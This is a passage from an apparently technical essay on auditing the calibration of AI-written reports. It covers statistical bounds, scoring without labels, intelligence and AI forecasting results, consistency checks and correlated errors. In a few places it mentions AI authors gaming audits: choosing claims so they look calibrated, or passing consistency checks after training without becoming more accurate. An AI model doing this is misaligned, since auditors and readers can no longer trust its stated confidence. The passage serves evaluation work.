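How precisely can anyone measure calibration error? Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a limit for authors whose confidence can take any value. It depends on the number of checks m, the error rate ε, and a number L that limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. With B bins, lumping different confidence levels together creates a bias of up to L/B, while chance creates an error of up to √(εB/m). More bins reduce the bias but leave fewer checks in each. At the best compromise, both are about

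(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Wang proves that no method using randomly chosen claims can improve on this rate in the worst case, except possibly by a logarithmic factor. Because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of checks, halving it takes eight times as many checks, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

The formula gives about 12 points for 120 checks, an error rate of 22% and L = 1, which is more than the 7.5 points measured in the invented report, but it is not a margin of error for that audit. With three fixed levels, the auditor never has to lump different levels together, so the bias disappears. The theorem also leaves a constant unspecified, which Wang sets to 1 for real benchmarks, and it describes the calibration curves that are hardest to measure. Wang uses the formula to conclude that typical improvements on seven of 11 benchmarks are too small to verify.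 This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, because benchmarks such as SWE-bench report accuracy, which is easier to measure than calibration. By Wang's figures, accuracy on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, can be measured to within about 0.6 points, compared with about 2.5 points for the calibration of one of the models tested.

Wang concludes that "better models are harder to audit." This is true only if the auditor looks for smaller gaps as the author becomes more accurate. The measurement error shrinks as mistakes become rarer, but the gap worth detecting usually shrinks faster. Measuring a gap of size δ at an error rate of ε takes about Lε/δ³ checks. If L is 1 and the auditor wants to measure gaps half the size of the error rate, this comes to 200 checks at an error rate of 20%, 3,200 at 5% and 80,000 at 1%. If the auditor only needs to measure a gap of five points,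 the requirement falls from 1,600 checks at an error rate of 20% to 400 at 5%.

Merely noticing a gap as large as the error rate takes far fewer checks. Wang puts the threshold at about 1/ε checks for an error rate of ε, or 20 checks if the rate is 5%. With fewer checks, the auditor would expect less than one error in the sample, so finding none would mean little.

An auditor can also gain precision by choosing which confidence levels to test. In Wang's procedure, the auditor uses half the checks on evenly spaced levels to find where the author is overconfident and where underconfident. The auditor uses the rest on levels where the direction of the author's error is clear, so the gaps can be averaged without taking absolute values. The error of the estimate is then about √(ε/m) and doesn't depend on L. With 2,000 MMLU questions chosen this way, the estimates for three AI models were off by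 0.8 to 0.9 points.

An auditor of a finished report has less freedom because they can't ask for more claims at a given confidence level. The invented report, for example, has only 50 checkable claims at 60% and none at 70%. Setting the number of claims to check at each level, as in the sampling plan, already provides much of the benefit.

### Does evaluation without labels give any information?

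Wang also claims that self-evaluation "provides exactly zero information about calibration" unless someone supplies labels, meaning verdicts known to be correct. The proof compares two cases with identical text and stated confidence, but the author is calibrated in one and badly miscalibrated in the other. A method that uses only the text must grade both the same, so it must be badly wrong about at least one.

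The argument shows that no such method can guarantee a good estimate in every possible case, but the method can still be informative in ordinary cases. Suppose that a report contains 20 pairs of contradictory claims, such as two different opening years for the same tram line, all stated at 95%. The auditor can tell that these claims are overconfident without checking any of them against a source, because at least 20 of the 40 must be false and a calibrated author would expect only two to be.

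Wang extends the result to AI judges, however capable, but the proof assumes that a judge would return the same verdicts whether the claims were true or false. That assumption is wrong for a judge that knows something about the subject or can look it up. DeepFact-Eval agreed with the reference answers on 87% of claims, so its verdicts clearly carry information. Wang is still right that without any labels the auditor would not know how far to trust the judge, which is why the audit includes known-answer claims.

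Wang's experiments add little support for the theorem. Wang tests whether a model's confidence is correlated with the size of its calibration gap across groups of answers, and counts the lack of a significant correlation as supporting evidence. One test found a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which implies only three groups. Other results imply four or five groups, and tests this small would miss most real correlations.

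### What scored intelligence reports show about human calibration

Canadian intelligence provides the closest precedent for auditing the confidence of written reports. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) reviewed about six years of reports by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. They listed 3,881 judgements, counting repeats once. A quarter were explanations of events, and 15% were conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). Of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 1,943 had numerical probabilities, which appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Outside experts could clearly determine the outcomes of 80% of these. A few more exclusions left 1,514 forecasts, 39% of the original list.

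Their Brier score was

0.016 − 0.182 + 0.240 = 0.074

and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 12.7 percentage points. Most of this was underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than stated, and those they called unlikely happened less often. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, by contrast, the experts were overconfident. The best of them explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts.

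Leaving out the vague forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes did a second calculation that included them, giving partial credit where the outcome was unclear. The Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they added the forecasts without numbers, treating each as 50%, the score was 0.097. The outcomes may also contain errors, since the two experts agreed on only 90% of the 50 forecasts they both judged.

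The analysts were most cautious about hard questions and about those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest this is because analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, whereas experts in an academic study answer anonymously. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group to confirm it.

This kind of underconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Treating the analysts' 75% as 90% and their 90% as 100%, with similar changes at other levels, cut the typical gap from 12.7 to 4.6 points. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying these adjustments. The same warning applies to the invented report, where reading "95%" as 85% relies on nine errors in one sample.

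A larger set of forecasts was also well calibrated but underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, started with 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 that they could code, converting words such as "likely" into numbers. Most intelligence organisations couldn't make such a comparison because they don't track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report that many people in the field resist measurement and prefer critical review.

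### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems have matched or nearly matched skilled human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives early results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark. Superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the leading AI models 0.122 to 0.136. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41.

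The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems just repeat the market prices they see. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had beaten the price they were given, and that the superforecasters had not beaten it either.

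Contests with new questions avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly pits ten professionals against the ten best AI forecasters, as teams. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer, with a p-value of 0.935. Professionals still took the top four individual places. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

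Good tournament results don't guarantee that an AI author's stated confidence in a report is right. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it unsettled how far the success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts. The test by Wang and colleagues shows that even the leading systems have weak spots. On about a quarter of the questions, the AI forecasters did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, whether or not they could search for evidence. That test used past events, with later information screened out. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, claims of parity based on such tests are suspect because information about outcomes can leak into them.

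### How a report differs from a tournament

Tournament organisers set the same questions for everyone, whereas the author of a report chooses which claims to make. A calibrated author whose claims are all 95% certain will have a Brier score of about 0.048, while an equally calibrated author whose claims are all 60% certain will score 0.24. The difference reflects the difficulty of the claims, not the authors' honesty or skill. An author who knows little can even look calibrated by choosing suitable claims, which is a problem for the later step on reports written to pass an audit.

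Comparing each score with the report's own base rate removes some of the difference. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this comparison for 3,000 prediction-market questions, because a low Brier score alone doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows about individual questions.

But the base rate depends on how the claims are worded. Tournament questions resolve "no" as well as "yes", while authors mostly write what they believe is true. Suppose someone rewrote half the claims at each level of the invented report as their opposites, so that "the line opened in May" at 95% became "the line did not open in May" at 5%. The Brier score would still be 0.171, but the base rate would fall to 50%, base-rate uncertainty would rise to 0.25 and resolution would rise from 0.008 to 0.086. The confidence levels would then explain 34% of the variation in outcomes instead of 5%, with no change in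 the report's content. Since the Canadian analysts forecast both likely and unlikely events, 34% is the fairer figure to compare with their 76%.

The invented report only barely beats the constant of 77.9%, so its confidence levels add little for a reader who already trusts most of the report. It clearly beats the 50% benchmark, which means that its claims and confidence levels together are better than knowing nothing.

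To compare two authors, the auditor needs claims that both address. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares models only on questions that both answered, and an auditor could do the same with two reports on one subject. The overlap may be small and will probably consist of the better-known facts, on which the authors are least likely to differ.

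## Claims whose truth cannot be established in time

The scores so far cover only the 340 checkable claims in the invented report. Suppose the other 60 are forecasts for the 2030s and judgements about what would have happened under different policies. Without assuming anything about these claims, the auditor can work out how much they could change the result.

### The range that needs no assumptions

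The sample implies that 264.8 of the 340 checkable claims are true. If all 60 uncheckable claims are false, 66.2% of the report's 400 claims are true. If all 60 are true, the share is 81.2%. The same calculation works at each confidence level.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Not checkable | Share true if all of those are false | Share true if all of those are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 80.8% | 85.8% |
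| 80% | 120 | 20 | 61.1% | 77.8% |
| 60% | 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| All (83.5% on average) | 400 | 60 | 66.2% | 81.2% |

The width of each range equals the share of claims that nobody can check, so a larger sample would not narrow it. The highest possible figure for the whole report, 81.2%, is below the stated 83.5%, but its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap.

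The result for the plain assertions is firmer. Even if all ten uncheckable ones are true, the estimated share that is true is nine points below the stated 95%, or about two and a half standard errors. For the claims stated at 60% confidence, the range is so wide that the author could be badly overconfident or badly underconfident.

### Assuming that the other claims are similar

To get a single figure, the auditor has to assume something about the 60 claims. The usual assumption is that, at each confidence level, uncheckable claims are true as often as checkable ones. Statisticians call this "missing at random". It allows hedged claims to be harder to check, as they are here, but not false claims to be harder to check than true ones with the same stated confidence. Applying the sample's results to all 400 claims gives

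200 × 0.85 + 120 × 0.733 + 80 × 0.60 = 306 true claims, or 76.5%

This is lower than the 77.9% for the checkable claims because most of the uncheckable ones are at the lower confidence levels.

Stated confidence may well be less reliable for claims that can't be checked in time than for those that can. An author can look up the year a tram line opened but not its passenger numbers in 2040, yet the report may state both without hedging. Authors may also work harder on claims they expect someone to check. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) raise this problem in *Replication Markets* for markets where people bet on whether studies will replicate. Bets on studies that nobody tries to replicate never pay out, so traders may concentrate on those they expect to be replicated. An AI model trained mostly on questions with known answers might likewise have learned suitable confidence levels only for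 such questions.

The error could also go the other way. The Canadian intelligence analysts were most cautious about hard questions, so an author who shares that habit might be right about difficult forecasts more often than their stated confidence implies.

The auditor can show how much the overall share of true claims depends on the assumption. The share falls by 1.5 points for every ten points by which uncheckable claims are less accurate than checkable ones. A weaker assumption, that uncheckable claims are true no more often than checkable ones at the same confidence level, puts the share between 66.2% and 76.5%. The top of that range is seven points below the average stated confidence, a gap of more than two standard errors.

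### Surrogate scoring rules

Another approach is to score the author against a currently available substitute for the truth. Suppose a panel of specialists votes on whether each of the 60 claims will prove true, and that it rejects 10% of the true claims and accepts 30% of the false ones.

Treating these votes as the truth would give the author a reason to misstate its confidence. If the author believes a claim is 95% likely, the chance that the panel accepts it is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87%. The author would therefore get the best expected Brier score by stating 87%.

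Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct for the panel's mistakes. Call the share of true claims it rejects e₁ and the share of false claims it accepts e₀. Let S₁ be the ordinary score for a claim that is true and S₀ the score for one that is false. The auditor needs a score A to give when the panel accepts a claim and a score B to give when it rejects one, such that the panel's mistakes cancel out on average:

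(1 − e₁) × A + e₁ × B = S₁ (if the claim is true)

e₀ × A + (1 − e₀) × B = S₀ (if the claim is false)

Solving the two equations gives

A = [(1 − e₀) × S₁ − e₁ × S₀] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)

B = [(1 − e₁) × S₀ − e₀ × S₁] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)

For a claim stated at 80%, the Brier score is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. With this panel, A is −0.06 and B is 0.94. The expected surrogate score is 0.9 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.3 × (−0.06) + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.64 if it is false. The surrogate score therefore matches the Brier score on average, which makes it unbiased and proper. But it means little for any single claim. For example, A is negative, which a real Brier score can never be.

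This is the same idea as the Rogan–Gladen correction for a checker's errors. Here too, a poor panel makes the result very noisy. For 60 claims stated at 80% confidence, of which 80% are true, this panel's mistakes would add a standard error of about 0.04 to the average Brier score. If the panel rejected 30% of true claims and accepted 50% of false ones, the standard error would be about 0.18, more than the invented report's score.

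The auditor also has to know the panel's two error rates. The auditor can measure them on checkable claims, but must then assume that the panel does equally well on uncheckable ones. This replaces an assumption about the author with a similar one about the panel.

Liu and Chen instead estimate the error rates from how often people agree. Suppose individual specialists have the error rates above and 70% of the claims are true. One specialist will accept 72% of the claims, two will both accept 59.4%, and three will all accept 51.8%. From these three percentages, the auditor can calculate the share of true claims and both error rates, as long as the auditor knows whether more than half the claims are true.

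The calculation assumes that the specialists make their mistakes independently. Suppose the auditor uses three copies of one AI model instead, and they always agree. If each accepts 72% of the claims, all three percentages will be 72%, and the equations will give 72% as the share of claims that are true and zero as the model's error rate.

Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of questions that people had answered. On US state capitals, its estimated error rates of 45% and 22% were exactly right. On skin lesions, it estimated 13% and 29%, but the true rates were 29% and 43%. On general knowledge, it underestimated both rates by 14 points. Shared mistakes would produce underestimates like these, but the results don't establish that they were the cause.

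Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used surrogate scores to pick out the best forecasters in 14 datasets without looking at the outcomes. Averaging only the selected forecasts gave a mean Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) of 0.113, compared with 0.145 for averaging everyone's. But on one set of questions about art prices, where the majority was right only 62% of the time, the selected forecasters scored 0.261, worse than everyone's average (0.237) and worse than always saying 50%. On another set, where the majority was right even less often, the selection helped.

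### Proxy and reciprocal scoring

In proxy scoring, the auditor compares the stated confidence with other forecasters' average probability instead of a true-or-false verdict. Suppose the real probability of a claim is q and the author states p. If the average forecast is sometimes too high and sometimes too low but equals q on average, then

expected squared difference = (p − q)² + variance of the average forecast

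As with the Brier score, the author does best by stating q. But if the other forecasters are all 20 points too high, the author's best choice is to be 20 points too high as well.

Proxy scoring is attractive because it is quick. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 resolved questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, needed nine months to do it. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a study of forecasts of unlikely events in which proxy scoring improved accuracy over no scoring, by about as much as Brier scoring did.

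Reciprocal scoring is a related method in which forecasters try to predict the forecasts of a separate group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment that tested the method with 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy, and another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to superforecasters' forecasts. A control group could win prizes only by lottery.

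The typical standardized error (lower is better) was −0.53 in the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also covered the forecasters' uncertainty ranges, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, and the difference was statistically significant.

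Lehmann objects that these participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when two groups of similar skill predict each other's forecasts.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters do this. In the summer of 2020, the teams estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Nobody could ever observe most of these effects. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

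The teams also forecast total deaths, which could be checked against the actual counts. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. The 2020 figure was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so they had not ruled it out. But their agreement on the policies is no evidence that they understood the pandemic well enough to estimate the policies' effects correctly. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

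### Why agreement can reward mistakes

Rewarding people for matching others' answers can penalize those who know more. In Lehmann's example, two people label a picture and earn a reward if their labels match. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to earn the reward by writing "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. Likewise, an author who has found an obscure document that overturns the accepted view would score badly against a panel that has not seen it.

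Forecasters can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could win by all saying zero. The remedy is to include at least one person who always researches the question properly, and to make sure the others know this. The others then have to do the research themselves to match that person's answer, provided that careful research leads everyone to the same number. This discourages laziness but doesn't prevent three careful people from making the same mistake.

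People exploit such rewards when it is easy. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which players of a simple, repeated game soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. Players who received a flat fee were more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy and honest reporting effortless, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem. In the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

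Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. A panel's forecasts can still help an auditor find uncheckable claims on which informed people disagree with the report. If the report states 30 uncheckable claims at 60% confidence and the panel gives them an average of 45%, the auditor can report a 15-point disagreement but can't call it overconfidence.

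### Probabilities that must fit together

An auditor can run consistency checks, like the earlier test for contradictory claims, without knowing outcomes or consulting other forecasters. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. Two claims that are each 80% likely must have at least a 60% chance of both being true.

Conditional claims allow a more demanding check. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 60% chance that the Port Arden tram line will reach the airport by 2035, and a 50% chance that airport parking will fall if it does. The chance of both must then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, but the forecaster puts it at 40%.

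Someone who accepted bets at these prices would be certain to lose money. For example, the forecaster buys a bet for $40 that pays $100 if the line reaches the airport and parking falls. The forecaster sells a second bet for $50 that pays $100 if parking falls, with the $50 refunded if the line never reaches the airport. The forecaster also sells a third bet for $30 that pays $50 if the line reaches the airport.

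| Forecaster's gain or loss | Line reaches airport, parking falls | Line reaches airport, parking does not fall | Line does not reach airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on both, bought for $40 | +$60 | −$40 | −$40 |
| Bet on parking, sold for $50 | −$50 | +$50 | $0 |
| Bet on the airport, sold for $30 | −$20 | −$20 | +$30 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. It proves that at least one of the three probabilities is wrong, but not which one.

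Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the size of the guaranteed profit. They tested forecasters built on eight AI models from 2024. They took questions from prediction platforms and news articles, generated sets of logically related questions and asked each question separately. An inconsistency counted as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, broke the negation rule this badly in more than half of the tests.

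They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions with known outcomes. A positive correlation means the more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, as in the airport example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
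| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The negation check may be a poor guide because a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it by always saying 50%. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

The correlations come from a small number of forecasters and partly reflect the fact that better models do better at everything. Still, the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check apparently measured something more specific. Because the correlations compare forecasters rather than claims, an auditor could use them to guess which of two authors is more accurate, but not to decide whether one author's "60%" is right.

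Consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, the forecasts passed the checks used for the adjustment more often, but they did not reliably pass other checks or become more accurate. One reason, according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), is that simple adjustments can improve one forecast by making a related one worse. The paper therefore recommends also considering the evidence behind each forecast.

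More recent work suggests that inconsistency persists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests models on stock market forecasts and finds that they differ more in consistency than in accuracy. Inconsistency is worse when the forecasts have many logical links, even for models that are consistent on simpler sets. More consistent models again tend to be more accurate.

The result also depends on how the auditor asks for the probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests models with questions asked separately and with all of them in one chat, and treats consistency within one chat as the weaker requirement. A report is like the single chat, because the AI author can see what it has already written. An auditor who finds few contradictions in the text could therefore ask the AI author about the same claims in separate sessions. Training can also make models more consistent, according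 to studies summarized in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), so a model trained on these checks may pass them without being more accurate.

### Early tests of long-range claims

For a forecast about 2040, the auditor can look for a related event that will happen or fail to happen much sooner. Suppose a report gives a 60% chance that Port Arden's trams will carry ten million passengers in 2040. The author thinks the council is 90% likely to fund a second line by 2028 if this forecast is right, and 50% likely if it is wrong. The probability of funding is then

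0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%

The author should raise the 60% to 73% if the council funds the line and lower it to 23% if it does not.

Suppose a report gives 60% confidence to a long-range claim, and an event that could happen by 2028 has a 90% chance if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Together these imply a 74% chance of the event. The outcome in 2028 tests the 74% directly, but it tests the 60% only if the 90% and 50% are right, and nobody can check those in 2028 either. One result would also be weak evidence about calibration, so the auditor would need early tests for many long-range claims.

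Good early tests of long-run claims are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most. Such questions can show two sides what evidence would narrow their disagreement, but the sides may converge on the wrong number if they share the same error. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" and acknowledge that the gains from better forecasting methods may be limited to the next one to five years.

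An auditor might instead hope that an author who is well calibrated about next year is also well calibrated about 2040. There is little direct evidence for this, because few people have recorded numerical forecasts that far ahead and waited for the results. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, may eventually provide some. Its 169 participants made forecasts, some for the distant future, about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and subject experts performed equally well on these overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

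Forecasters who perform equally well overall can still differ on particular subjects. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the advances in AI that later occurred, while the experts had given 24.6%. These figures leave out the advances that did not occur, so they do not measure calibration, but they are a reason not to assume that a good record in one subject carries over to another.

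An auditor with several years of reports by the same author could compare its calibration on forecasts one, two and three years ahead. If overconfidence grows with the time horizon, the auditor has good reason to distrust the author's confidence in claims about 2040. If it doesn't, trusting that confidence still requires assuming that the pattern continues beyond the third year. The comparison is harder with AI authors, because developers often replace a model before its three-year forecasts resolve.

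## Errors shared between claims, and conclusions that rest on many of them

The probability calculations so far have treated errors as independent, but claims in a real report are often wrong for the same reason. If all the tram figures in the invented report came from the council's outdated construction plan, for example, the number of stops, the length of the line and the opening date may all be wrong. Several claims can also be wrong because the author converted every cost at the wrong exchange rate, or mistook a column of journeys for a column of passengers and repeated the mistake in every comparison between cities.

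### The design effect

Statisticians describe how strongly claims fail together with a correlation, ρ, between the outcomes of two claims from the same source. If ρ is 0, learning that one claim is false says nothing about the others. If it is 1, the claims from a source are either all true or all false. When 5% of claims are false and ρ is 0.3, finding one false claim raises the probability that another claim from the same source is false to

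0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 33.5%

Suppose m of the checked claims share a source, and the outcome of each has variance v. The variance of the number of true claims is m × v for the claims themselves, plus ρ × v for each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs:

m × v + m × (m − 1) × ρ × v = m × v × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of checks by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent checks that would give the same amount of information.

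Suppose the 60 plain assertions the auditor checked rest on 12 sources, with five claims per source and a correlation of 0.3 between errors in claims from the same source. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 60 checks give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The gap between the stated 95% and the measured 85% is then 2.4 standard errors instead of 3.6.

| Correlation within a source | Design effect | Effective sample size | Gap in standard errors |
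|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 43 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 27 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 18 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 12 | 1.6 |

Even 2.4 standard errors overstates the evidence, because errors that come in batches produce high counts more often than a bell curve predicts. If the claims were independent, a calibrated author would have nine or more false claims in about 0.3% of audits. The beta-binomial model, which is commonly used for clustered errors, puts the figure at about 3%, and allowing for the three confidence levels tested raises it to about 10%. The range of error rates compatible with the sample also widens, from 7–27% to roughly 4–34%, and now includes the 5% that the author implied, so the strongest evidence of overconfidence in the report is only suggestive.

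This correction matters for judging whether the author's "95%" is generally too high, because one bad source may be bad luck. It doesn't affect the estimate of how many of this report's 190 checkable plain assertions are true. The auditor drew the 60 at random from all 190, so the margin of error is the same however the false claims are grouped.

Using the average number of claims per source can understate the problem. If one source supported 27 of the 60 claims and 11 others supported three each, the average would still be five. But the design effect depends on how many claims share a source with a typical claim, so m should be

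(27² + 11 × 3²) ÷ 60 = 13.8

The design effect is then 4.8, and the 60 checks are worth only about 12.

### Estimating the correlation

The auditor can estimate ρ from the checks. Twelve sources with five claims each give 120 pairs of claims that share a source. Suppose that one source accounts for four of the nine false claims, another for two, and three others for one each. Both claims are false in seven of the 120 pairs, or 5.8%, whereas independent errors at a rate of 15% would give 2.25%. The estimate is

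ρ ≈ (0.058 − 0.0225) ÷ (0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.28

This estimate depends heavily on the source that had four errors, and would be 0.01 without it. Because there are so few sources, the auditor should report the result for several values of ρ, or combine audits of the same author to get a better estimate.

The auditor should count two news articles that repeat the same press release as one source, even if the report cites them separately. Grouping claims by citation won't reveal a shared method, so the auditor can also regroup them by how the author derived them and check whether errors cluster more under that grouping. If the author is a deep research agent, its log may show which pages it had open when it wrote each claim.

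### Sampling by source

For a report with many sources, the auditor can draw sources first and then a few claims from each. This saves time because the checker only has to find and read each source once. Suppose that takes 90 minutes, and checking each claim takes another 30. The sampling plan sets aside 120 hours for plain assertions, which would pay for any of the following, again with ρ at 0.3:

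| Claims per source | Sources | Claims checked | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 96 | 74 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 75 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 | 68 |
| 10 | 18 | 180 | 49 |

Checking two or three claims per source is best here. More generally, the best number is about

√[(time per source ÷ time per claim) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

which gives √(3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 2.6. To give every claim the same chance of selection, the auditor can draw sources in proportion to how many claims they support and then check the same number from each.

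When a claim turns out to be false, the others from its source are worth checking, since each now has a 33.5% chance of being false. The auditor should leave the results of these checks out of the estimate, as with other targeted checks.

### When different AI systems make the same mistakes

Correlated errors also reduce the value of a second checker. Suppose two AI checkers each misjudge 10% of claims. They would both misjudge the same 1% of claims if their errors were independent, but 5.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. In that case, the second checker would miss more than half of the first one's mistakes.

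Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Models may agree partly because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and multiple-choice tests may not resemble checking a report. But the result is a good reason not to count three AI checkers as three independent opinions.

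People and AI systems may share fewer errors. In the DeepFact experiment, the specialists working alone and the first AI checker were both wrong about the same 16 known-answer claims, close to the 15 expected if their errors were independent. But planted errors are a poor test of misconceptions that specialists and AI models share.

### From premises to a conclusion

Readers often care most about a conclusion that needs many claims to be true at once. Suppose one conclusion in the invented report needs 20 plain assertions, each with a 95% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is

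0.95^20 ≈ 36%

If the premises are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true is 95%. If each is false in a different 5% of cases, so that one is always false, the chance is zero. An auditor who doesn't know how the premises depend on one another can say only that the chance is between 0% and 95%. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3, it is about 75%. This correlation makes it more likely that all the premises are true, although it also makes the audit less informative.

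Overconfidence in the premises has a much larger effect on the conclusion. If each premise is only 85% likely, as the sample suggests, there is a 4% chance that 20 independent premises are all true. Each would have to be 99.75% likely to guarantee a 95% chance that all 20 are true, however they depend on each other.

These figures are for the premises. The conclusion can still be false if it does not follow from them, and it can be true despite a false premise if it has other support. To find which premises are necessary, the auditor can suppose each one in turn is false, with the rest true, and check whether the argument still works.

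Sometimes any one of several premises is enough to support a conclusion. For example, two traffic counts might each be enough to show that fewer cars entered the centre of Port Arden. That argument fails only if both counts are wrong, which is more likely if they share a source of error.

A Bayesian network can represent both kinds of argument. It is a diagram in which each claim or possible cause of error is a point, with arrows to whatever depends on it. Each point has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the points that lead directly to it. Here, one point would be whether the road sensors worked, with arrows to both traffic counts. Suppose the sensors had a 90% chance of working, and each count has a 95% chance of being right if they worked and a 20% chance if they did not. Each count then has an 87.5% chance of being right overall.

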